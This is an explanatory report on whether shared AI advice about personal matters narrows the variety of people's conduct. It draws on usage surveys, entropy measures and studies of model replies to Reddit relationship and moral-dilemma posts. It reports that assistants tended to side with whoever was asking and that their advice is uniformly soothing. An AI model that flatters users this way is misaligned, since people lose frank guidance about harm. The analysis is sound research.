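# Whether Shared AI Advice on Personal Matters Makes People Behave More Alike

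## What the question is and how variety in conduct is measured

People ask general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how to word an apology, whether to skip a wedding, or whether to leave a husband. Answers to such questions about dealing with other people are interpersonal advice. A few companies now supply this advice to a very large number of people, which raises the question of whether those people will come to behave more alike. This outcome is usually called homogenization, meaning a fall in the variety of what people in a population do, say or decide.

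A woman whose sister-in-law insults her cooking at a family dinner might describe the scene to an assistant that evening and ask how to respond. Thousands of other people might ask much the same question that week. Without the assistant, some of them would let the insult pass, some would talk privately to the person who insulted them, some would answer back, and a few would ask a relative to step in.

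AI advice makes people's conduct more alike only if the assistants give similar advice, enough people act on it (called "uptake"), and nothing else restores the variety. The last condition gets less attention than it should. People adapt advice to fit their own relatives, remember only half of it, or do the opposite out of irritation. The effect also depends on where people would otherwise have gone for advice. If each person would have asked their own mother, a few assistants have replaced thousands of different advisers, but if they would all have read the same newspaper advice column, one shared source has replaced another and conduct may hardly change.

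The way developers build assistants gives some reason to expect similar advice. They first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a model that can continue a text in almost any voice. In post-training, they train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers until it responds as a helpful assistant. Everyone who opens the app uses the same finished model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one such adjustment. Because earlier models too often sided with whoever was asking, Anthropic, which makes Claude, constructed artificial relationship problems, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. A single round of training like this can change the relationship advice that every user of the next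 model gets.

### How many people ask

ChatGPT, the biggest assistant, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that the Chinese outlet DoNews relayed in December (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Most of what those people type isn't about personal matters, so the total doesn't show how many of them seek advice on such matters.

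The best-known breakdown of ChatGPT use comes from OpenAI's own study of 1.5 million conversations, running to mid-2025. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classes 49% of messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" (getting the model to produce something) and 11% as "expressing". Asking includes recipes and tax rules, though, and the category relevant here is much smaller. The Washington Post reporter Gerrit De Vynck noted in *ChatGPT's most searched* that 1.9% of conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, a share OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the same 1.9% as a share of messages, which works out at about 47 million messages a day, at a time when ChatGPT had little more than half its present users.

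The 1.9% could be too high or too low as a measure of personal advice. It includes people who were only thinking aloud. But if a woman asks ChatGPT to draft a reply to her sister-in-law, her request is probably counted under "writing", which has its own subcategory for personal communication, even though the draft gives her advice whether or not she asked for any.

Anthropic's categories fit the question more closely. It sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Requests for facts or general opinions did not count. About 6% of the conversations qualified, or 37,657. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Relationship guidance therefore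 made up about 0.7% of the filtered sample, or slightly more with parenting, which Anthropic counted separately. Claude's users are not representative of the general population, and the conversations were sorted by automated graders.

Shares of conversations can't show how many people ask for advice, since one person may ask daily and another once a year. That takes surveys, and two decent ones were conducted in the United States in 2026. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% use chatbots and that 10% of all adults use them "for emotional support or advice". *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May survey by Elon University and the polling firm YouGov, which screened about 4,000 internet-using adults. Its headline figure of 27% who are "AI companion users" is a poor guide to advice-seeking,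 because anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement qualified. Of that 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices in the previous six months, which is about 10% of internet-using adults.

Two differently worded questions both lead to an estimate of one in ten, which is mildly reassuring, though neither isolates advice about other people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon institute behind the survey, reports a higher figure for a looser question. It found that 53% of the companion users agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, which would be about 14% of internet-using adults. Companion users are concentrated among adults under 50, and those aged 18 to 44 are more likely than older users to have sought personal advice (43% against 30%).

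Outside the United States, the evidence comes from volunteers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. They recruited through a site for paid online piecework, so the sample is young and at ease with computers. Personal matters, as opposed to work or coursework, made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Conversations in which people shared feelings or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth. This growth came more from changes in people's habits than from changes in who was using ChatGPT, since the share rose by 13.7 percentage points between a person's first three active months and their last three.

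One of the two researchers then read 400 of these expressive conversations in full. Nearly all went beyond venting and included a request about what the person had disclosed. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there, which is a question about a local norm put to a product used worldwide.

These figures measure exposure, meaning how many people shared advice could reach, but not whether anyone behaved differently. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends, professionals or something they had found online.

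### The advice, the person and the population

People arguing about whether AI makes behavior more alike often confuse three claims. The first is about variety in the advice. A researcher can test it without involving any advice-seekers, by putting the sister-in-law question to several assistants a hundred times each and comparing the answers. The second is about change in one person, the difference between what she did and what she would have done without the advice. Nobody can observe both, so experimenters randomly choose who receives advice and compare them with people who don't. The third, which matters most here, is about how much conduct varies across a population.

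Evidence for one of these does not settle the others. Identical advice does not change conduct if everybody ignores it. People can also change a great deal while the population stays as varied as before. If an assistant persuades one man to speak up when he would have kept quiet, and another to keep quiet when he would have spoken up, both have reversed course but the mix of responses is the same.

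Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The convergence paradox* that some of the confusion comes from applying terms for groups, such as algorithmic monoculture (many decision-makers relying on the same model), to individual minds. They also distinguish how similar AI answers are from how similar a person thinks they are, which can be an overestimate or an underestimate. In their example, a writer who always words her requests the same way gets similar drafts and concludes that the system can produce only one kind of thing, when a different request would have produced plenty of variety.

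The paper is conceptual and reports no data, but its distinction is useful because it shows that a user's complaint about always getting the same talk about boundaries is weak evidence about the advice and no evidence about what people do. It also claims that homogenization affects behavior only through perception, which seems wrong for interpersonal advice. The thousands of people with rude sisters-in-law each see one answer and never compare answers, so their conduct could become more alike without any of them noticing.

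### Counting the variety

To say that conduct has narrowed one needs a number for how varied it was. Counting the different responses won't do, because a response that one person in a thousand chooses would count for as much as one that half the population chooses. A better measure starts from entropy, a quantity from information theory. If *p* is the share of people who choose a given response, then

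$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad N = e^{H}$$

where *H* is the entropy and *N* is the effective number: how many equally common options would give the variety observed. Four equally popular responses have an effective number of 4. If everyone does the same thing it is 1.

In a made-up example, 40% of people let the insult pass, 30% talk to the sister-in-law privately, 20% answer back and 10% ask a relative to step in. The four terms of the entropy are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 1.280, and *e* to that power is 3.60. These four responses therefore have as much variety as about 3.6 equally common ones.

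The table shows what happens when some fraction of people, drawn evenly from all four groups, adopts the same response on an assistant's recommendation.

| | Let it pass | Talk privately | Answer back | Ask a relative | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared advice | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.60 |
| 15% move to talking privately | 34% | 40.5% | 17% | 8.5% | 3.47 |
| 60% move to talking privately | 16% | 72% | 8% | 4% | 2.36 |
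| 15% move to asking a relative | 34% | 25.5% | 17% | 23.5% | 3.88 |

In the last row, variety went up even though everyone who moved had followed the same advice, because the advice favored something few people had been doing and so evened out the shares. But as more people move to asking a relative, the effective number peaks at 3.89 when about 17% have moved, returns to its starting value at about 38%, and falls to 2.82 at 60%. A researcher could therefore correctly report that shared advice increases variety if they measured early, or that it reduces variety if they measured later.

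One American adult in ten asks chatbots for personal advice. If all of them asked about this quarrel, were told to talk privately, and did so, the effective number would fall from 3.60 to 3.53. Real uptake will be lower, and nobody consults an assistant about every quarrel, so at present rates of asking, the direct effect on the whole adult population should be small. It could be a good deal larger among the young, or if the people who ask influence those who don't.

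The effective number can also measure variety among advisers. When Rainie and Husser asked the companion users which chatbot they use most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% named Gemini, and the rest were spread over eight other answers, which gives an effective number of about 3.9. Of these users, 53% regularly use only one chatbot. This is a very small pool of sources compared with thousands of mothers and best friends, although two people who consult the same assistant may get different answers.

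One weakness of the measure is that researchers must decide what counts as one response. "Talk privately" covers both a cold two-line message and a tearful hour on the phone. If everyone who talks privately began to use the same wording, the effective number in the table would not change. The measure also treats all options as equally different, though letting an insult pass is surely closer to a mild private word than to a shouting match. Results can therefore depend on how finely researchers sort the answers, and a study that reports no narrowing in what people decide may have missed a narrowing in how they carry it out.

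### Moving together and growing alike

When conduct varies by degree, a common shift, in which many people move in the same direction, is easy to mistake for homogenization. For example, three people's replies to an insult might rate 3, 6 and 9 on a ten-point scale of bluntness. If advice softens each reply by two points, the ratings become 1, 4 and 7. The average drops from 6 to 4, but the gaps between the ratings stay the same. If advice instead moves each reply halfway toward a 4, the ratings become 3.5, 5 and 6.5. The average drops from 6 to 5, and the gaps halve.

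Only the second change is homogenization, but an experiment that compares the average replies of advised and unadvised people would find softer replies in both cases. Researchers have to measure the spread of replies to distinguish the two changes. The distinction is less clear at the ends of a scale, where shifting everyone equally can erase some differences. If everyone's reply softens by five points, the two gentler people both end up at the bottom of the scale.

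Measured variety also depends on which people are compared. Within-group variety is how much members of one group differ from each other, and between-group variety is how much the groups' averages differ. For example, two towns of equal size might handle family quarrels differently. In the first, 80% of people take a quarrel to an older relative and 20% confront the offender directly. In the second, these percentages are reversed. The effective number is 1.65 within each town and 2.00 when the towns are pooled.

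Now everyone in both towns consults one assistant, which recommends each course half the time, and everyone follows its advice. Each town splits evenly, so variety within each rises to 2.00. The pooled figure is still 2.00, but the two towns no longer differ. A researcher who sampled one town would report that people had become more varied, and one who pooled the data would report no change. Neither result would show that the difference in local custom had disappeared.

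An assistant that tailored its advice to local custom could do the opposite. If it advised everyone in each town to do what most of their neighbors already did, and everyone complied, each town would become uniform, with an effective number of 1.00. The towns would then be as different from each other as possible, and the pooled figure would again be 2.00.

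## How alike assistants' advice is when the situation is the same

On Reddit's r/relationship_advice forum, people describe trouble with a partner, strangers give advice, and readers vote on the replies. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave the text of 11,565 posts written between October 2025 and January 2026 to four language models, with no instructions. He then compared each model's answer with the highest-voted human comment of reasonable length.

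The main measure, the leave ratio, is based on counts of expressions from two lists. One list contains expressions for leaving, such as "break up", "divorce" and "run", and the other contains expressions for staying, such as "forgive", "compromise" and "communicate". The ratio is the number of leaving expressions divided by the total from both lists, so it is 1 when only leaving expressions appear and 0 when only staying expressions appear.

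| | Top-voted comment | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek v3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

The 153 high-consensus posts are those where at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned toward leaving. Many describe controlling partners or affairs. Van Nuenen concludes that the models identify harm but rarely tell the person to act on it, even when the case is clear. This doesn't seem to be because they miss the harm. When asked to classify the problem, all four models put it in a harmful category on 891 posts, but their advice on those posts had a leave ratio of only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum.

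The phrase "however clear the case" goes too far. Every model used more leaving language on the 153 posts than overall, and each stayed at roughly the same fraction of the human figure (going from 64% to 66% for Gemini and from 38% to 43% for GPT-4.1-nano). The models' advice does respond to how bad things are, but it starts from a lower level than the human advice. Van Nuenen chose these posts because their comments used a lot of leaving language, so the human score was bound to be high.

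One pair of replies illustrates the numbers. A woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticizes her friendships and has begun timing her trips to the grocery store. The top comment calls this controlling behavior, says she is allowed to have friends and doesn't need his permission to live her life, and tells her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano's answer calls her situation "a really challenging dynamic" and her frustration completely understandable, then suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling.

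The comment names what the husband is doing and suggests something the wife can do alone. The model's answer names what she is feeling, and both of its suggestions need his cooperation. A woman who followed the comment might look for somewhere else to live, while one who followed the model's advice would talk with a man who times her shopping. The forum isn't obviously right. As van Nuenen points out, the commenters have heard only one side of the story and can't know whether she is able to leave.

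The models also use words like "boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth" on almost every topic. When a woman asked about splitting rent with a partner who earns more, the forum's answer was to divide it in proportion to income, while a model's answer was that she should honor her boundaries around financial security. Van Nuenen measures how evenly such words are spread using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across topics divided by the average. A lower value means more even use, and it is 0.99 for the forum comments and 0.39 for the models.

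But a coefficient can be low just because the average is high. Multiplying each coefficient by its average in the table gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 therapy words for the comments and 2.9 for the models. By this rough arithmetic, the amount of therapy talk varies about as much from topic to topic in both. But the comments on some topics contain almost none, while the models' answers always contain a fair amount.

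The study has some serious limits. Van Nuenen picked models that are cheap to run, and the most capable ones might give franker advice. The word lists are crude, since advice to "communicate" to your husband that you are leaving him counts as advice both to communicate and to leave. They seem to get the direction right, though, because the human reply leaned more toward leaving in 76% of the 50 pairs that two people checked by hand. The forum is an extreme case because voters reward blunt verdicts, and van Nuenen chose it for that reason. The models' advice probably differs less from an ordinary friend's than from the forum's.

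The models can also give blunter advice than they do by default. When van Nuenen told them to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap between their answers and the forum's shrank by 38% for language about leaving and by 48% for hedging. But the models gave explicit permission to act less often than the forum did, and that gap widened.

### Repetition within and between models

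Van Nuenen collected one answer per model for each post, so his data can't show how much a model's advice varies when many people bring it the same problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation by collecting 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot conversations. Most such requests are for creative writing, ideas or explanations, so the results are only indirect evidence about personal advice.

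Researchers compared the replies using embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity score of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

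Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the effect. Two replies to the same request will share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length even if they make different points, so replies to unrelated requests are too low a baseline. Their baseline was pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the baseline share, a much smaller difference than 0.8 against 0.1.

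The models also differ from one another. When Jiang and colleagues selected the 50 most similar replies to a request, the replies came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, that number would be 1 if every model gave its own distinct answers, and about 22 if it made no difference which model one asked.

Counting ideas is more informative than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all replies, but much of that variety came from replies that offered several metaphors. Among replies that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

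Counting advice would raise the same problem. An assistant might answer the woman with the rude sister-in-law by listing four things she could do, always starting with a private talk. Counting everything on the list gives an effective number of 4, and counting only the first item gives 1. If most people try the first suggestion, the lower figure better predicts what they will do.

How people ask also matters a great deal. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, had ten models write about or name a well-known chemist, poet, physicist and so on, using 36 prompts for which there were hundreds of acceptable people. They then counted the distinct valid names in ten replies:

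- Ten separate conversations, each with the plain request, produced 2.9 names on average.
- Ten separate conversations, each listing the earlier names and ruling them out, produced 7.8.
- One conversation with nine follow-ups asking for a different person produced 8.2.

Asking for ten answers at once also helped, but less than follow-ups did. It raised GPT-5.2's total across all the prompts from 41 names to 96, while follow-ups raised it to 124.

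The figure that matters for the variety of conduct is 2.9, because it describes what ten people see if each asks once. One person who keeps asking can get eight different answers from the same model, but the other nine won't see that variety unless they keep asking too. A user who experiments with an assistant could therefore conclude that its advice is varied, even though its users mostly get the same advice.

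Small changes in wording made little difference to the count, and raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, had little effect either. In one published example, Gemini 3 wrote about the chemist Antoine Lavoisier at two different temperatures, though the title and prose changed. Answers did differ between models. When asked to prove a standard theorem in number theory, the Gemini models consistently used one argument, while the GPT models tended to use another.

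A request for "a well-known chemist" contains nothing that would favor one answer over another, whereas two people asking for advice about rude in-laws will describe different dinners and histories. These details could make the advice vary more than the names did in Kirsten and colleagues' study. Their result is best taken as showing how models behave when people supply few details.

### Disagreement about who is at fault

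Models look far less uniform when researchers ask them for verdicts on everyday conflicts. On another Reddit forum, r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 of these posts and had each model choose one of the forum's five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. The models agreed poorly with each other, but each was moderately to highly consistent with itself when asked again.

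One post was about a woman who refused to go into a store and buy the morning-after pill for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the woman, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the sister, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both. Most of their explanations discuss the same few considerations, mainly the sister's anxiety, the duty to help her and the benefit of facing one's fears, but the models differ in which of these decides the verdict.

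Because models disagree with each other but are each consistent, whether a person hears that she was in the wrong depends partly on which app she has, and people with the same app tend to hear the same thing. Variety across the population would then come from people using different products, and there aren't many of those. In the Elon University survey, the effective number of chatbots that companion users rely on most was only about 3.9. Even if every product gave a different verdict, the effective number of verdicts these people heard could not exceed 3.9 unless the products varied their own answers.

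These seven models are now old, and three of them were tiny. The same two researchers later tested four larger models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on 2,939 newer posts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found even less variation within each model. They asked each model for a verdict 15 times on each of 200 posts. The average entropy of the answers corresponds to an effective number of 1.07 verdicts for GPT-4.1 and 1.29 for DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four.

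The verdicts were much less stable when the same story was told differently. Trivial edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question unchanged would. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. The form of the question mattered even more, as two ways of asking it, both listing the verdicts as options, led to the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

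People with the same problem will describe it differently, so the advice they get will vary somewhat, but not in a useful way. If two women in the same position get opposite verdicts because one writes more formally, the difference doesn't make the advice fit either of them better.

Hardly anyone gives an assistant five verdicts to choose from when asking for advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried giving models only the story. Two people read 100 of the replies, a sample weighted toward ambiguous ones, and agreed only 66% of the time on which of the five verdicts a reply implied. When someone asks for advice in the usual way, tactful wording may largely hide the clear disagreements that models show in experiments.

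### Tone, blame and what to do

Models can give relationship advice in a similar tone and still disagree, as the four in Van Nuenen's study did. All four were much more positive than the forum comments, scoring between 0.63 and 0.97 on a measure of sentiment, compared with 0.13 for the comments. But DeepSeek's leave ratio was nearly twice GPT-4.1-nano's.

DeepSeek and GPT-4.1-nano give different answers to a woman whose boyfriend expects her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his apartment, and tells her he "could just hire a chef". DeepSeek calls the relationship servitude and ends its reply with "RUN". GPT-4.1-nano thanks her for her honesty, sorts the same problems under seven numbered headings and ends by suggesting she might reconsider the relationship.

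A model can answer any question in a warm, careful tone, but its verdict depends on how it weighs the particular facts against each other. As the story of the two sisters shows, a slight difference in weighting can reverse that verdict. So models that write in almost the same style may still reach different verdicts.

What people do depends more on the action an assistant recommends than on its tone or its view of who was at fault. One assistant might tell the woman that her sister-in-law was rude, and another that they both behaved badly. If both then suggest a private talk, she does the same thing either way, so the disagreement about blame doesn't add variety to how people handle such quarrels. It might still affect how she feels during the talk, or whether she opens with an apology.

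Tone also has some influence, because people borrow wording. Thousands of women might each open the private talk by saying that they value the relationship and want to share how the comment made them feel. This similarity would not show up in a count of actions. Shared wording matters most when people ask an assistant to draft the message for them.

None of these studies counted the actions that assistants recommend. The leave ratio comes closest, but it measures vocabulary and covers only one kind of decision. The method Schaeffer and colleagues used on metaphors would work just as well here. Researchers could collect a few hundred replies to each of a set of family quarrels, label the first action each reply recommends, and compute the effective number of recommended actions for each quarrel.

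### One friend or many

A measure of how similar one model's replies are would need a baseline. A friend who heard the same story fifty times would also repeat herself, probably more than the model does over fifty replies, so an assistant's advice isn't especially narrow compared with any single friend's.

A friend, unlike an assistant, advises only a handful of people. A thousand women with rude sisters-in-law would consult about a thousand friends, who would disagree with each other even if each were entirely predictable. A fair comparison for the whole population is therefore between the advice of those thousand friends and a thousand replies from the few assistants that would replace them.

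Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, with an average of 32 human judgments each, and asked each model to judge each dilemma as many times as humans had. The models matched the commenters well when nearly all of them agreed. When the commenters were split about evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average, usually because a model kept giving the same answer. A gap that large would turn an even split into 84 to 16, lowering the effective number of answers from 2 to about 1.55.

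Spreading the questions over all ten models they tested reduced this gap only to about 0.30. This is disappointing because people's use of different assistants is the most obvious source of variety in AI advice. It also suggests that although the models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study often disagreed, they covered a narrower range of opinion than people do.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons for their judgments than the commenters did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values and found that the ten most common made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned and 35.2% of those the commenters mentioned. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. The difference was smaller within a single dilemma, where the average entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for commenters. If 1 stands for an even spread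 over all 60 values, these figures are equivalent to about 7 and 10 equally common values.

Forum commenters are a flawed stand-in for friends. They choose which posts to answer, can read each other's replies, and don't know anyone involved. A friend often knows the people involved and may have to see them again. It is hard to say whether this would make friends' advice more or less varied than the commenters'.

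Van Nuenen used the top-voted comment, which is a worse stand-in for studying variety because voting has already reduced many opinions to one. His leave ratios are shares of words, not replies. If they were shares of replies, the top comments on the 153 high-consensus posts would have an effective number of 1.47, and each model's answers would have one between 1.9 and 2, so the forum's advice would be more uniform than the models'. People who switched from the forum to an assistant would hear less about leaving. That would shift the advice they get in the same direction, but van Nuenen's data don't show that it would become less varied.

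Votes are not a reliable sign of quality either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counselors, to judge replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline, without telling them which were AI-generated. These judges ranked the replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments. The rankings don't measure how varied the advice is, since a thousand AI replies could each be better than the reply they replaced and still be more alike as a group.

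Advice from people's friends would make the best baseline, but it is getting harder to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues asked people to answer three of the open-ended requests, but left the answers out of their comparison because they suspected AI had written most of them.

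## Why training narrows advice and what widens it

Text prediction, the first stage of training, shouldn't narrow a model's advice much. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and training reduces its average error, the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who wrote a given answer and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. The error is smallest when the two match. A model that reproduces the shares in the made-up quarrel (40% let the insult pass, and 30, 20 and 10% choose the alternatives) has an error of 1.28, while one that puts 97% on letting it pass and 1% on each alternative has an error of 2.78. Prediction therefore favors common answers only in proportion to how common they are.

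*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests that post-training lacks this property. The paper compares people's answers to international opinion surveys with models' answers before and after post-training. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups choose each answer in the same proportions. After post-training, the distance from American respondents grew from 0.36 to 0.52 for one of Google's Gemma models and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models, but it barely changed for GPT-3. Even before post-training, every model was further from American respondents than Japanese respondents were, at 0.26.

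### Example answers and ratings

Post-training usually starts with example answers. Developers then train the model on comparisons between better and worse answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives scores. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of variety through these stages in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage. The researchers collected 16 replies to each request across 15 sets of tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the replies differed in meaning.

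Developers trained one version of Olmo on about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other AI models, and it lost 62% of its variety at that step. They trained another version on a broader set of sources, and its variety was 38% below the starting point after the same step. Training on comparisons then reduced the second version's variety by a further 23 points, compared with 4 for the first. By the end, the first version had kept 34% of the original variety and the second 38%. Broader examples seem to have delayed the loss without preventing it, but the comparison is imperfect because the developers built the second version on top of the first.

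Olmo's stories became more varied in wording, but their variety of meaning fell by more than half. If the same happens with advice, thousands of women could receive differently worded replies that all recommend a private talk. Questions about contested values had some of the largest losses in variety, including 78% on one set for the version with two teachers. But Karouzos and colleagues point out that embeddings can't show which viewpoints have disappeared.

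A fairly small set of examples can affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. It also cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety but training on comparisons destroyed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the training step that reduces variety differs between model families. It also reports that some models, on some data, give more varied answers than the people they are supposed to match.

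The comparisons often come from human raters. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which people rank several replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the assistant to score well with the second model. In one influential project, the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Developers also use AI models as raters. One was told to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say, and polite, friendly people rarely tell a stranger that a quarrel was her own fault.

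Ratings can narrow advice even if raters have no preference between the options. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame typicality bias, a tendency to favor familiar text. Suppose raters add a small bonus of $\alpha \ln q_i$ to an answer that the original model gives with probability $q_i$. Developers normally train for high ratings minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the best new probabilities are

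$$q_i' \propto q_i^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the exponent is 2, and the shares of replies in the quarrel example go from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to about 53, 30, 13 and 3%. The effective number falls from 3.60 to 2.94. With an exponent of 4, it falls to 2.07, and 72% of replies recommend letting the insult pass. Zhang and colleagues found the bias in real sets of ratings, so this cause has better support than most.

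A third suspicion is that ratings favor comforting advice. People care how advice affects them over months, but raters judge it as they read it, which gives soothing replies an obvious advantage. The best evidence comes from a study of whether assistants can respond in ways other than soothing.

### Five styles of advice

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) scored replies on two scales. Hedonic impact runs from −1 (hard to hear) to +1 (soothing). Agency and reality orientation runs from −2 to +2. On the second scale, a reply scores low if it distorts the facts or takes the decision away from the person, 0 if it is purely practical, and high if it helps them see their situation and choose for themselves. The two scores place each reply in one of five styles, which the table illustrates with invented replies to the woman whose sister-in-law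 insulted her cooking.

| Style | Hedonic impact | Agency and reality | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | Soothing or neutral | Positive | That sounds hurtful. What would you like to be different at the next dinner? |
| Stoic | Hard to hear | Positive | You have laughed this off for years, so she may think you don't mind. Will you tell her? |
| Technician | Neutral | Zero | Phone her this week and mention only that one remark. |
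| Enabler | Soothing, or neutral with a negative agency score | Zero or negative | You did nothing wrong. She's obviously jealous of you. |
| Doomer | Hard to hear | Zero or negative | She'll never respect you, and you let it happen. |

Enabler and Doomer are meant to be comfort and challenge done badly. Under the scoring instructions, a bare order such as "Just leave him now" bypasses the person's own judgment. Some of the blunt forum advice that van Nuenen compared with the models' gentler replies would therefore count as a failure, which is debatable when the husband is timing his wife's shopping trips.

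The researchers took 1,280 situations from 13 Reddit forums, on subjects from debt to domestic violence. They compared the top-rated human comment on each with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were given the post but not the name of the forum. Three other AI models then judged the style of every reply.

| | Human comments | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
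| Healer share, judged by GPT-5.4-nano | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Healer share, judged by Gemma | 13.8% | 78.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| Healer share, judged by Qwen | 14.5% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 65.4% |
| Effective number of styles, GPT-5.4-nano | 3.87 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| Effective number of styles, Gemma | 4.65 | 2.10 | 2.82 | 3.10 |
| Effective number of styles, Qwen | 4.37 | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.78 |

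By all three judges' ratings, the models reassure more than people do and use fewer styles. The near-total uniformity, with effective numbers of 1.01 to 1.45, appears only when GPT-5.4-nano is the judge. Its scores matched one researcher's 73% of the time on hedonic impact but only 47% on agency, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

These effective numbers also measure a different kind of variety from the one discussed so far. They count styles across 1,280 different situations, so they reflect whether an adviser changes approach when the problem changes. An assistant could score well by comforting the grieving, challenging the selfish and giving tax advice to the indebted, while still giving every woman with a rude sister-in-law exactly the same advice. A low score suggests that advice is poorly matched to the problem, but it is only weak evidence about how much advice varies among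 people with the same problem.

Kumar and colleagues gave 1,652 situations to the published copies of Olmo to see where the reassuring style comes from. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the Healer share was 26.9% after text prediction, 70.2% after example answers, 78.2% after comparisons and 74.0% after the final reinforcement learning. The share also rose overall with the other two judges.

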